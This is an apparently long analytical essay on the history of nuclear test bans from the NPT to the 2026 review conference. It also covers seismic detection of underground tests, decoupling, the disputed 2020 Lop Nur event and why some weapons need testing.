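The outline of the NPT was already visible in these talks. In August 1962 Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Soviet ambassador that the two governments worried about different countries, but both would be better off if none of those countries built the bomb. The Soviet Union feared a nuclear-armed West Germany. It particularly disliked an American plan for a Multilateral Force, a fleet carrying nuclear missiles under the joint control of several NATO members. The United States saw the fleet as a way to satisfy West Germany without giving it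 nuclear weapons of its own.

China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, made the spread of nuclear weapons a more urgent issue. A committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, told President Lyndon Johnson in January 1965 that stopping it should become a much higher priority. American officials feared that India and Japan would respond to China by building weapons, and that each new nuclear state would make it harder for others to go without them. The United States and the Soviet Union each presented a draft treaty in 1965, but the Soviet draft would have ruled out the Multilateral Force.

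Johnson let the plan for the fleet lapse, and by the end of 1966 the negotiators had a compromise. Nuclear states would promise not to hand over weapons, or control of them, to anyone. The text did not mention the American bombs already stationed in Europe, which stayed in American custody. The Soviet Union got a treaty that would keep West Germany from controlling nuclear weapons, and the United States kept its arrangements with NATO. Critics saw the treaty as two powers protecting their advantage, an idea that political scientists later developed into a theory of superpower collusion.

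The two powers still needed other states to join, and those states bargained for the treaty's promises on civil technology and disarmament. West Germany and Italy objected to permanently giving up the option of nuclear weapons, so the final text ran for only 25 years, after which the parties would decide how long to extend it. Many non-aligned governments also wanted a comprehensive test ban, but they got only a sentence in the preamble recalling that aim. India called the treaty discriminatory and did not join.

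### Pauses without a treaty, 1985 to 1992

American, Soviet and British negotiators tried again for a comprehensive ban between 1977 and 1980, but the talks lapsed as relations worsened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Soon after becoming Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev unilaterally stopped Soviet tests from 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join him.

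President Ronald Reagan declined to join the Soviet pause in testing. His officials argued that the Soviet Union had just finished a heavy round of tests and that nobody could yet verify a ban well enough. They also wanted to test new weapons and check old ones for as long as the United States relied on nuclear deterrence. Gorbachev extended the pause several times and in 1986 let American scientists place seismographs near the main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

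The offer resembled Khrushchev's 1958 offer, which led to a joint pause. One likely reason for the different result is that underground tests caused much less public alarm. Another is that Reagan's government had weapons it wanted to develop, whereas Eisenhower's scientists had told him that a ban would preserve an American lead.

Protest did affect Soviet testing soon afterwards. In February 1989 radioactive gas escaped from an underground explosion at Semipalatinsk, and the poet Olzhas Suleimenov started a mass movement against the site. The Soviet authorities cancelled many of that year's tests. Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, closed the site in August 1991. That October Gorbachev announced a one-year moratorium as part of an exchange of arms reductions with President George H. W. Bush, and Russia continued it after the Soviet Union broke up. President François Mitterrand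 suspended French testing in April 1992, shortly after green parties did well in regional elections.

Congress began the American pause in testing over President Bush's objections. Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell attached it to a spending bill in 1992. The law stopped tests for nine months, then allowed up to 15 more, mainly to improve safety, and banned them after September 1996 unless another country tested. Bush signed it a month before an election. The usual explanation is that the same bill funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas, his home state. The end of the Cold War had weakened the case for new warheads, but the timing also depended on this budget bargain.

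The United States never conducted any of the 15 tests. President Bill Clinton extended the pause in July 1993 and kept it in place when China tested that October. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* links two directives he signed that year to a programme for maintaining warheads without explosions.

### The bargain of 1995 and the CTBT

The NPT's initial 25-year term ended in 1995. The nuclear powers wanted to extend the treaty indefinitely, and the other members knew they would lose their best source of leverage once they agreed. At a conference in New York that May, the parties made the treaty permanent without a vote. In the same package, they adopted principles that called for a comprehensive test ban no later than 1996, agreed to hold stronger reviews every five years, and passed a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

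China tested three days after the conference ended. In June, France's new president, Jacques Chirac, announced a final series of tests in the Pacific, which provoked boycotts and riots. Neither government left the test-ban talks, which suggests that they accepted a ban partly because they could finish their tests first.

Negotiations on the CTBT began in Geneva in January 1994. At first several nuclear powers wanted to exempt very small explosions, but each proposed a different limit, and states without nuclear weapons opposed any exemption. France and the United States stopped seeking one in August 1995, after American scientific advisers concluded that the country could keep its weapons reliable without such tests. Britain and Russia followed. In June 1996 China dropped its demand to exempt peaceful explosions. The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, but according to the Arms Control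 Association, all five nuclear powers in the NPT understand the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction.

The negotiators also had to decide which states must ratify the treaty for it to take effect. Britain, China and Russia insisted on including India, Pakistan and Israel, which led to the list of 44 states. India objected to this pressure. It also complained that the treaty set no date for disarmament and left the nuclear powers free to improve their weapons in laboratories. India blocked the text in Geneva, where decisions required consensus, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly approved it in September 1996 by 158 votes to three, but India did not join.

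The United States was the first country to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty but has not ratified it. The Senate's Republican leaders held no hearings on the treaty for two years, then scheduled a vote with less than two weeks' notice. On 13 October 1999, 48 senators voted for it and 51 against, but approval required 67 votes. Opponents said that small tests could escape detection and that the country might one day need to test again to keep its arsenal reliable.

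Similar objections had failed in 1963, but Kennedy's treaty allowed underground tests to continue. He had also worked for months to win over the Joint Chiefs and doubtful Republicans. Clinton had the support of the military leadership in 1999, but the directors of the weapons laboratories were less reassuring. Many Republicans also distrusted a president they had tried to remove from office earlier that year.

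### How well the explanations fit

Public pressure explains much of why governments agreed to limit testing in the 1950s and early 1960s, when officials discussed it constantly in private. It worked mostly against tests whose effects people could see or measure, which helps explain why governments ended atmospheric tests but not underground ones. The clearest later case of protest directly restricting a test programme is Kazakhstan.

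Saving money is a weak explanation for the American decisions. Underground tests cost more than atmospheric ones, and monitoring would also have been expensive. An American official estimated in 1960 that 22 control posts in the Soviet Union would cost between $1 billion and $5 billion. After 1963, to reassure the Joint Chiefs, the government spent at least $1.6 billion over 30 years keeping ships, aircraft and laboratories ready to resume atmospheric tests. Cost may have mattered more in Moscow. The CIA thought in 1963 that Khrushchev hoped better relations would allow him to cut defence spending, and Gorbachev had a failing economy.

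The end of the Cold War plausibly explains the testing pauses of 1990 to 1992, but it cannot explain the agreements of 1958 and 1963, which governments reached during some of the most dangerous years of that conflict.

Throughout the record, some officials believed their country had tested enough, but they seldom all agreed. Bethe told Herter in 1958 that the United States had weapons of "every type in every yield". In 1963 the Joint Chiefs still wanted tests in every environment to maintain superiority. American presidents were most willing to stop testing when their advisers expected a ban to preserve a lead. The Soviet decision to resume testing in 1961 shows that such a pause can be unstable if the other side believes it is behind.

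The motive Washington and Moscow most clearly shared was to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and it explains the NPT better than any other. It is less convincing as the main reason for the test bans, because American analysts expected a ban to achieve little by itself.

Governments' confidence that they could detect a test affected whether a treaty could cover it. In both 1963 and 1999, the best argument against a comprehensive ban was doubt about detecting underground explosions. Monitoring improved greatly between those years, but the dispute continued because officials and senators also disagreed about how much risk of cheating to accept.

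### Testing and the NPT from 2023 to 2026

Russia withdrew its ratification of the CTBT in November 2023 but remained a signatory and kept its monitoring stations running. President Vladimir Putin said he wanted to mirror the American position.

President Donald Trump gave a similar reason for his testing order of October 2025, citing other countries' testing programmes in a post published about an hour before he met China's president, Xi Jinping. Three days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests were "system tests" and "not nuclear explosions" (Fortune, 2025).

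Other American officials have since suggested otherwise. According to *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026), Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told a UN disarmament conference in February 2026 that Trump had meant Russian and Chinese tests that produced a nuclear yield. DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw said that month that the United States "will return to testing". *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) interpreted this as readiness to carry out small nuclear explosions. A Hoover Institution analysis concluded that the size of the planned tests was still unclear.

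The American case rests mainly on alleged secret tests too small for others to confirm. Since 2019, the State Department's yearly compliance reports have accused Russia of past experiments that released some nuclear energy, and in 2026 officials also accused China of a test in 2020. Technical need is a smaller part of the argument. Kimball (2025) notes that the US government has found it does not need explosive tests to keep the arsenal reliable, but that the Trump administration will not ask the Senate to approve the CTBT.

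Russia has answered with a conditional promise. Grigory Berdennikov, a veteran Russian arms control diplomat, said in September 2026 that his country would not be the first to break the moratorium, according to Sputnik Serbia's *Јасна порука Москве* (2026). Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy in Vienna, said in November that Russia would take "adequate measures" if the United States or others resumed testing, according to RT's *Ульянов* (2026). The Russian state owns both outlets. The United States and Russia each make their restraint depend on what the other does or appears to do.

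New START, the last treaty limiting how many long-range nuclear warheads the United States and Russia could deploy, expired in February 2026. The two countries now have no agreed limits on their arsenals for the first time since 1972, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). A Russian deputy defence minister said in November that building facilities for nuclear forces was a priority (Lemon, *Russia Prioritizing Nuclear Weapons Infrastructure as NATO Tensions Spike*, 2026).

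The NPT's members met in New York that spring for their five-yearly review, which ended on 22 May without an agreed document for the third time in a row. The main dispute was over whether to state that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats quoted in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) said the American delegation insisted on this wording. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft forward.

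The earlier failures also came from regional disputes. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, an idea that went back to the bargain of 1995. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. Goodman (2026) argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, even if they cannot ignore them.

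The nuclear powers also weakened the text on their own duties. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists passages that were cut or weakened in the final draft, including those on low-yield testing, a successor to New START and a halt to the production of fissile material. The draft still supported the CTBT and opposed new tests, although the American delegation had resisted this language. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, said that the treaty's legal obligations remained in force. But she said that nuclear-armed states were wrong to assume other countries would keep their promises if the nuclear powers did not disarm. Non-nuclear states made the same argument in 1968 and 1995.

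Some work on reassurance continues. In September the NNSA, which maintains American warheads, set off an underground chemical explosion in Nevada to improve detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). In October *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that Washington was pressing for an exchange of visits with China. Arms control groups had suggested similar measures at test sites in 2005, but some governments called the idea premature. In November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

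## Detecting tests: seismic experiments and monitoring data

Critics of a full test ban doubted in 1963 and again in 1999 that anyone could reliably detect underground explosions, because the only sign of a well-buried one may be a tremor. Seismologists have to pick out that tremor, locate its source and decide whether an explosion or an earthquake caused it. The last step is hard because a one-kiloton test in Nevada has a magnitude of about 4, and there are about 7,500 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more.

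### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An underground explosion pushes rock outward in every direction. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other along a fault, which pushes the ground in some directions and pulls it in others. Both events send out several kinds of wave. P-waves arrive first, squeezing and stretching the rock as sound does air. S-waves arrive later and shake the rock from side to side. Surface waves spread along the earth's outer layer at much lower frequencies than either.

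Seismologists can rule out many events as explosions by their depth. Nobody has drilled much deeper than 12 kilometres, so an event 30 kilometres down must be an earthquake. Seismologists estimate depth partly from the delay between a P-wave and its echo off the surface above the source. Richards and Zavales cite a 1983 study of events of magnitude 4.5 or more, in which 90 percent were either deeper than 30 kilometres or more than 25 kilometres out to sea.

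In the 1950s experts hoped to distinguish explosions from earthquakes by first motion, the direction the ground moves when the first P-wave arrives. An explosion should push the ground upward at every station, while an earthquake should pull it downward at some of them. In practice, background noise often hides the start of a weak wave, so nobody can tell which way the ground moved first.

A better method compares the P-wave with the surface waves. Seismologists give each its own magnitude, *m*b for body waves (those that pass through the earth's interior, such as the P-wave) and *M*s for surface waves. One unit of magnitude means a tenfold difference in the size of the wave. A fault several kilometres long takes a second or more to slip and produces large, slow surface waves. An explosion is smaller and much quicker, so its surface waves are weak for its *m*b. After an American test in the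 Aleutian Islands in 1965, *M*s was 3.9. An earthquake with the same *m*b would typically have had an *M*s of about 6.1, which means surface waves some 160 times larger. In Nevada the average gap was smaller, a factor of about six, but explosions and earthquakes still formed two separate groups down to magnitudes below 4.

Surface waves from smaller events may be too weak to measure. Seismologists then compare P-waves with S-waves at stations within about a thousand kilometres, because explosions usually produce relatively weak S-waves. Kitov and Rozhkov (2017), in *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks*, applied this method to North Korea's tests and found that the explosions lay 20 or more standard deviations from the average for the aftershocks. They warned that the result might not apply to ordinary earthquakes in the same area.

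None of these methods can distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same strength, but detecting radioactive gas can. Fission produces several radioactive isotopes of xenon, a gas that hardly reacts with rock and can seep up through cracks. Their proportions help distinguish a bomb from a reactor or a medical isotope factory. Failing to detect xenon is only weak evidence that no nuclear test took place, since deep rock may hold the gas until it decays.

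### The early experiments, 1957 to 1961

The first contained underground test, Rainier, had a yield of 1.7 kilotons. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected it no more than 250 miles (about 400 kilometres) away, then raised the distance to 3,700 kilometres after scientists protested. The longer distance depended on one record from Alaska, which showed many other signals of about the same size that day. About ten earthquakes as strong as Rainier happen worldwide each day. Analysts can therefore learn little from a tremor at one station until they match it with records of the same event from other stations.

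Rainier was still the only underground nuclear explosion available for study when experts met in Geneva in the summer of 1958. They accepted only first motion as a way to identify explosions, so they needed a network dense enough to record it clearly. Two American physicists, Richard Latter and Harold Brown, calculated that identifying 90 percent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. William Penney of Britain suggested a compromise of 170 posts and a five-kiloton threshold, which the conference adopted. The Soviet experts estimated that this network would leave 20 events a year unidentified, and the Americans estimated 100.

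The United States set off another series of underground tests that October, but only two gave useful seismic data. American scientists concluded that the Geneva network's threshold would be closer to 20 kilotons than five. Carl Romney, a seismologist working for the US Air Force, told Congress in 1959 that the Soviet Union and China had 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that resembled five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero. Romney had assumed nearly three times as many earthquakes as there were, underestimated what the network could do, and overestimated the yield that a given magnitude implied.

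Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could have monitored the treaty the United States had wanted in 1963. Officials could not have known this in advance, and some experiments gave them good reason to doubt it. In December 1961 the United States exploded a three-kiloton device, Gnome, in a bed of salt in New Mexico. Seismic waves travelled through the crust there at speeds analysts did not expect, so the analysts calculated a depth of about 130 kilometres, when the true depth was about 350 metres. On that evidence they would have classified Gnome as an earthquake.

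### The theory of decoupling and the Sterling test

In early 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described a way to hide an underground nuclear test. An explosion packed tightly into rock crushes and melts its surroundings and sends out strong seismic waves. If the bomb hangs in a large cavity instead, the hot gas expands and loses pressure before it reaches the walls. If the cavity is big enough, the rock springs back without breaking, and far less energy leaves as seismic waves. Latter calculated that this technique, called decoupling, could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, which would make a 300-kiloton explosion look like a one-kiloton explosion.

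Latter and Hans Bethe, who supported a test ban, presented the theory to Soviet scientists in Geneva later that year. Bethe recalled that the Russians seemed stunned that Americans thought them capable of cheating on such a scale. The Soviet scientists accepted the theory but said nobody had proved it would work in practice. An American panel had already estimated, more cautiously, a tenfold reduction. Chemical explosions in cavities in 1960 supported the principle but not the factor of 300.

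The United States tested decoupling with nuclear devices only after the Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT). In October 1964 it exploded a 5.3-kiloton device, Salmon, in a salt dome near Hattiesburg, Mississippi, leaving a cavity about 34 metres across. In December 1966 engineers set off a 380-tonne device, Sterling, inside that cavity. The seismic signal was about 70 times weaker than expected from an explosion of that size in solid salt, so Sterling looked like an explosion of five or six tonnes. Latter was right that a cavity could hide most of an explosion's strength, but the reduction factor was less than a quarter of the maximum he had predicted.

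### The yield formula and the charge of Soviet cheating

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 raised a different problem. Neither side needed to hide its tests, but each had to judge from a distance whether the other was staying below 150 kilotons. Seismologists estimate yield from the body-wave magnitude *m*. For the Balapan area of Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, a study published in 1992 found

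*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*,

where *Y* is the yield in kilotons. The logarithm of 150 is about 2.18, so a test exactly at the limit has a magnitude of

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18 ≈ 6.1.

American analysts knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada, where explosions of the same size produce smaller magnitudes. Suppose an analyst applied a Nevada constant 0.4 lower, 4.05, to the same Soviet test. The estimated yield would be

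log₁₀ *Y* = (6.08 − 4.05) / 0.75 ≈ 2.71, so *Y* ≈ 510 kilotons.

The Nevada relation that Richards and Zavales quote, *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*, gives a yield of about 470 kilotons, so a legal test would appear to have more than three times the permitted yield.

The two sites differ mainly because of the rock beneath them. The upper mantle under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of a P-wave's energy, while the old, cold rock under eastern Kazakhstan transmits it well. An early hint of this came in 1960, when Soviet engineers set off 660 tonnes of TNT in Kirgizia and reported a signal as strong as that of a five-kiloton test in Nevada. Albert Latter refused to believe the report without more details, but seismologists now consider it plausible.

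The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that several Soviet tests had probably exceeded 150 kilotons. Its analysts made some allowance for geology, so the calculation above exaggerates their error, but they disagreed about how much to make. The CIA changed its method in 1986 and lowered its estimates of Soviet yields. Even with the right constant, an error of 0.2 in a single magnitude reading could make a 150-kiloton test look like anything from 80 to 280 kilotons, so one high reading was weak evidence of cheating. The dispute still helped stall the treaty in the Senate, according to a summary in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*

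The two governments dealt with the problem in 1988 by letting each other measure a test at close range. In this Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists measured an explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and Americans measured one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The American method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed and shortened the cable as it spread through the rock, and instruments recorded how fast the cable shortened. A larger explosion drives a faster shock, so the scientists could calculate the yield without using seismic magnitudes.

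Both explosions had planned yields between 100 and 150 kilotons. Seismologists could compare the directly measured yield of a Soviet test with its magnitude at distant stations, and the comparison supported the higher constant for Semipalatinsk. Stronger verification terms, which included similar measurements at larger tests, finally brought the treaty into force in 1990. The experiment did not help with the harder problem of verifying a comprehensive ban, because a violator would set off a small explosion in secret.

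### The International Monitoring System

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) provides for a monitoring network, the International Monitoring System (IMS). By February 2026 the CTBTO had certified 307 of the 337 planned facilities. The network uses seismic stations, underwater microphones, sensors for infrasound (sound too low for people to hear), and detectors for radioactive particles and gases.

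Fifty primary seismic stations send data to Vienna continuously, and 120 auxiliary stations send data on request. Many stations are arrays, which combine signals from instruments spread over several kilometres. A passing wave reaches the instruments in a predictable order, so analysts can align the recordings and add them together, which strengthens the signal and partly cancels random noise. Sensitivity increases at most with the square root of the number of instruments, so an array of 16 can be up to four times as sensitive as a single instrument. Software flags sudden increases in ground motion at each station and looks for signals at different stations that could have come from the same source, and analysts then review the results.

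Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, said the network can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly three percent of the Hiroshima yield. By the Semipalatinsk formula, a well-coupled explosion (one packed tightly into rock) of that size has a magnitude of about 4.2. This fits the network's record around Lop Nur, China's test site, where Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, estimated that the catalogue of reviewed events is complete only down to about magnitude 4.

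The network also records many weaker events. Richards and Zavales put the limit for locating events in Eurasia and North America at about magnitude 3.25, or about 25 tonnes by the same formula. The two figures are compatible because locating some small events is easier than finding all of them and identifying their causes.

Analysts can detect even smaller explosions by searching for a signal that resembles the record of an earlier event at nearly the same place. Kitov says that this method, waveform cross-correlation, can reduce the detection threshold by a factor of ten. At known test sites, recordings of old explosions might reveal new ones with yields of only a few tonnes, according to a 2020 report cited in Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026). The method works less well for a test far from any recorded event.

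The network detected all six of North Korea's tests. The first, in October 2006, probably yielded less than a kiloton and came before many stations were in place. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up xenon from it. No station found xenon after the 2009 test, and after the 2013 test it took more than seven weeks to appear. The 2017 explosion was far larger. *North Korea's Underground Nuclear Tests Are Reactivating Dormant Earthquake Fault Lines* (Phelan, 2026) reports that the US Geological Survey gave it a magnitude of 6.3.

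This record is good evidence that the world's seismologists will detect a test that a government makes no effort to hide, even at a modest yield. It is weaker evidence that they would detect a concealed test, because North Korea announced its tests, carried them all out at one site, and wanted other governments to believe they were real.

### What a state could still hide

The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, studied how nuclear tests might evade detection in 2002 and 2012. *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (Ford, 2026) reports that the 2002 study found monitors could identify explosions of a kiloton or more with high confidence in any environment, if the tester took no special steps to hide them. In hard rock the limit was often about 100 tonnes, and at Russia's test site on Novaya Zemlya it was 10 tonnes or less. These two limits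 are lower than the CTBTO's 500 tonnes partly because they apply to well-studied places and because national intelligence agencies have their own instruments.

The Academies took decoupling seriously and used Sterling's factor of 70 as the best result on record. Liang reports that their 2012 study largely confirmed the earlier findings but gave a factor of only 20 to 40 for cavities in hard rock. The Academies also said that a tester would have trouble predicting how much decoupling a particular cavity would provide. If it reduced the seismic signal less than planned, the signal could expose the test.

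Size is another obstacle. Kitov estimates that hiding one kiloton takes a cavity about 20 metres in radius, which has a volume of

(4/3) × π × 20³ ≈ 33,500 cubic metres,

or about 13 Olympic swimming pools. The volume has to grow in proportion to the yield, so ten kilotons would need ten times as much. Engineers must remove that rock without satellites noticing, keep the roof from falling in, and stop radioactive gas from leaking through cracks. Salt is easier to hollow out with water and seals gas in better, but a state needs a thick deposit in a suitable place. A long tunnel is simpler to dig than a round chamber, but Kitov says that chemical explosions in tunnel-like cavities were only five to ten times weaker than normal.

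Decoupling is therefore far more practical for a test of a few hundred tonnes than for one of several kilotons. Liang notes that, according to the 2012 study, tests between 100 tonnes and a kiloton could still help a country improve some weapon designs. American scientists are trying to get better at detecting such tests. The chemical explosion in Nevada in September 2026 took place in a tunnel to imitate a decoupled nuclear test (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

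### The event of 22 June 2020

In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno of the US State Department accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said that China had used decoupling to hide its tests and was preparing for explosions of "hundreds of tons". Later that month, his colleague Christopher Yeaw said that an IMS station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away at Lop Nur. According to *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026), Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. He ruled out typical mining, where engineers usually fire many charges in sequence.

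The Semipalatinsk formula gives a rough idea of the yield:

log₁₀ *Y* = (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 ≈ −2.27, so *Y* ≈ 0.0054 kilotons.

That is about 5 tonnes if the explosion was well coupled. If a cavity weakened the signal 70 times, as in the Sterling test, the true yield would be about 380 tonnes. With the factors of 20 to 40 for hard rock, it would be 110 to 220 tonnes.

The formula is unreliable for an event this small because seismologists derived it from far larger explosions at another site, whose magnitudes they could average over many stations. If magnitude fell by a full unit for each tenfold drop in yield below one kiloton, rather than by 0.75, the estimated yield would be 20 tonnes for a well-coupled explosion and 1,400 tonnes for one decoupled by a factor of 70. Published estimates also vary. Yeaw suggested about 10 tonnes for a well-coupled nuclear explosion. *Allegations of a Chinese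 Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) reports that NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, estimated 3 to 15 tonnes.

Experts also disagree about the rock at the site. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, describe it as part of a salt lake and well suited to decoupling. But Liang says China's earlier tests there were in granite or other rock, which would make the factor of 70 too high unless China had moved to a different kind of ground.

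China rejected the accusation as a pretext for American testing. Its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited Floyd's statement that the IMS had found no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026) quotes him as saying this "fully demonstrates" that the charge was false. That goes too far, because Floyd's statement also put the network's detection threshold at 500 tonnes, so it could have missed a smaller test.

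On 17 February the CTBTO said that the IMS had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 UTC that day. Both were far below the threshold, and the organisation could not determine their cause with confidence from this data alone. Osugi found it unclear why the CTBTO had not mentioned them earlier. The two statements are consistent, since a network can record a tremor without detecting signs of a nuclear test.

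NORSAR also found a signal, and its P-waves were strong compared with its S-waves, as expected from an explosion. But Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology and verification, told Brumfiel that the signal was weak and came from a single station. Small earthquakes can look like explosions under those conditions. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

Another theory is that the first event was an explosion that left a cavity, and the second was the cavity's roof falling in. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the German foreign policy institute SWP, says that this is "precisely what happened". The CTBTO's data do not support so firm a conclusion. A collapse would happen in the same place as the explosion, but the CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart. The locations may be wrong by tens of kilometres, so the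 theory remains possible, but two small earthquakes would also fit the data.

SWP also argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tonnes suggests a nuclear explosion, because it would be too large for the experiments that the CTBT allows. But SWP reaches that yield by assuming that China used decoupling, which is part of what the United States has to prove. Without that assumption, the event could have been a chemical explosion of a few tonnes, or not an explosion at all.

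Other public evidence has not settled the matter. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and found no significant change, though China could have tested elsewhere or left no visible trace. Kitov searched IMS data from 21 to 23 June by cross-correlation before he knew the time of the alleged test. He found 30 possible events across a wide region, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred during the day, which he took as a sign of mining and other industry. According to Osugi, nobody has announced detecting radioactive gas from the event.

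Christopher Ford, who once held DiNanno's post, finds the American claim highly credible. He points out that no seismograph could show China's preparations for future tests, so officials must also have secret intelligence. The State Department had raised concerns about Lop Nur in a report drafted before the alleged test, including China's use of explosive containment chambers. Outsiders cannot check this intelligence, and Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether any existed beyond the public seismic readings. Ford is also not neutral, as he helped to prepare the report and has long favoured small American tests.

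Seismologists had much less trouble with a larger event, of magnitude 4.8, near Lop Nur on 27 February 2022. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the tremor's waves looked more like those of earlier earthquakes than those of past nuclear tests. A magnitude 4.8 event moves the ground about 110 times as much as one of magnitude 2.75, and many more stations record a usable signal.

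### Why nobody can inspect the site

Countries cannot use the CTBT's procedures for small or disputed events until the treaty enters into force, which still requires ratification by the United States and China, among others. Under Article IV, the United States could then, for example, ask China to explain a suspicious event or request an on-site inspection. Inspectors would look for aftershocks, signs of drilling and radioactive gas. Governments could also announce large chemical explosions in advance to avoid suspicion.

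Even a working inspection system would depend on good seismic data. The treaty limits each inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres and 50 kilometres in any direction, so one inspection could not cover both locations that the CTBTO published. An inspection would also have to start quickly, because xenon-133 loses half its radioactivity in about five days and argon-37, another gas that inspectors look for, in about 35. Any of these gases produced in June 2020 had decayed long before the United States made its accusation.

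Governments could still agree to voluntary checks. *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2026) says the technology exists to improve the IMS further, at a cost. Political agreement has so far been harder to reach. According to the Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Yeaw said China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its Nevada site. China and Russia also declined the Biden administration's invitation to send observers to Nevada, SWP reports.

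## What ended when testing ended: weapon design and peaceful nuclear explosions

A secret test of a few hundred tonnes matters only if designers learn something from it that they could not learn in a laboratory. The claim that ending tests held back weapons also depends on whether designers needed tests to learn such things. Designers can trust some nuclear weapons without ever exploding one, but others have parts that work only inside a real nuclear explosion.

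### Weapons built without a test

The gun-type bomb is the easiest to trust without a nuclear test, as Hiroshima showed. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), a country with modest technical skill could rely on laboratory measurements and non-nuclear trials if it had the highly enriched uranium. South Africa built six weapons this way, all lighter and more modern than the Hiroshima bomb, and later dismantled them.

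An implosion bomb is harder, but the Academy thought a technically capable state could now copy the Nagasaki design "with some confidence" without a full-scale test. The state's designers would still need many non-nuclear experiments and would be unsure of the exact yield. The Academy was somewhat less confident about an untested version light enough for an ordinary Scud missile, which would weigh 450 to 900 kilograms instead of four tonnes.

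Pakistan probably had a working device years before its first test in May 1998. Its scientists began "cold tests" in 1983, setting off the explosives around a core that could not start a chain reaction. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush would no longer certify to Congress that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. But China had reportedly given Pakistan a design tested in 1966, so Pakistan may have relied on China's test.

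Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. Historians generally believe that it assembled its first devices just before the war of June 1967. The main evidence that it ever tested one is a double flash of light that an American Vela satellite recorded on 22 September 1979, over the ocean between southern Africa and Antarctica. A nuclear explosion in the air flashes twice because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball. A White House panel concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not nuclear and suggested that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite. Other American government scientists thought it was a test, partly because underwater microphones had recorded a matching sound. Those who think it was a test mainly suspect Israel, perhaps with South African help. Even if they are right, Israel had already had the bomb for about 12 years, so the flash matters more for judging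 how advanced its weapons are.

### Why compact thermonuclear weapons need tests

Designers call the fission bomb inside a thermonuclear weapon the primary. Most modern primaries use boosting, which the United States first tested in 1951. Designers put a little deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, into the core. Fission heats this gas until it fuses, releasing a burst of neutrons that split much more of the surrounding metal. A boosted primary can therefore be smaller and lighter for the same yield.

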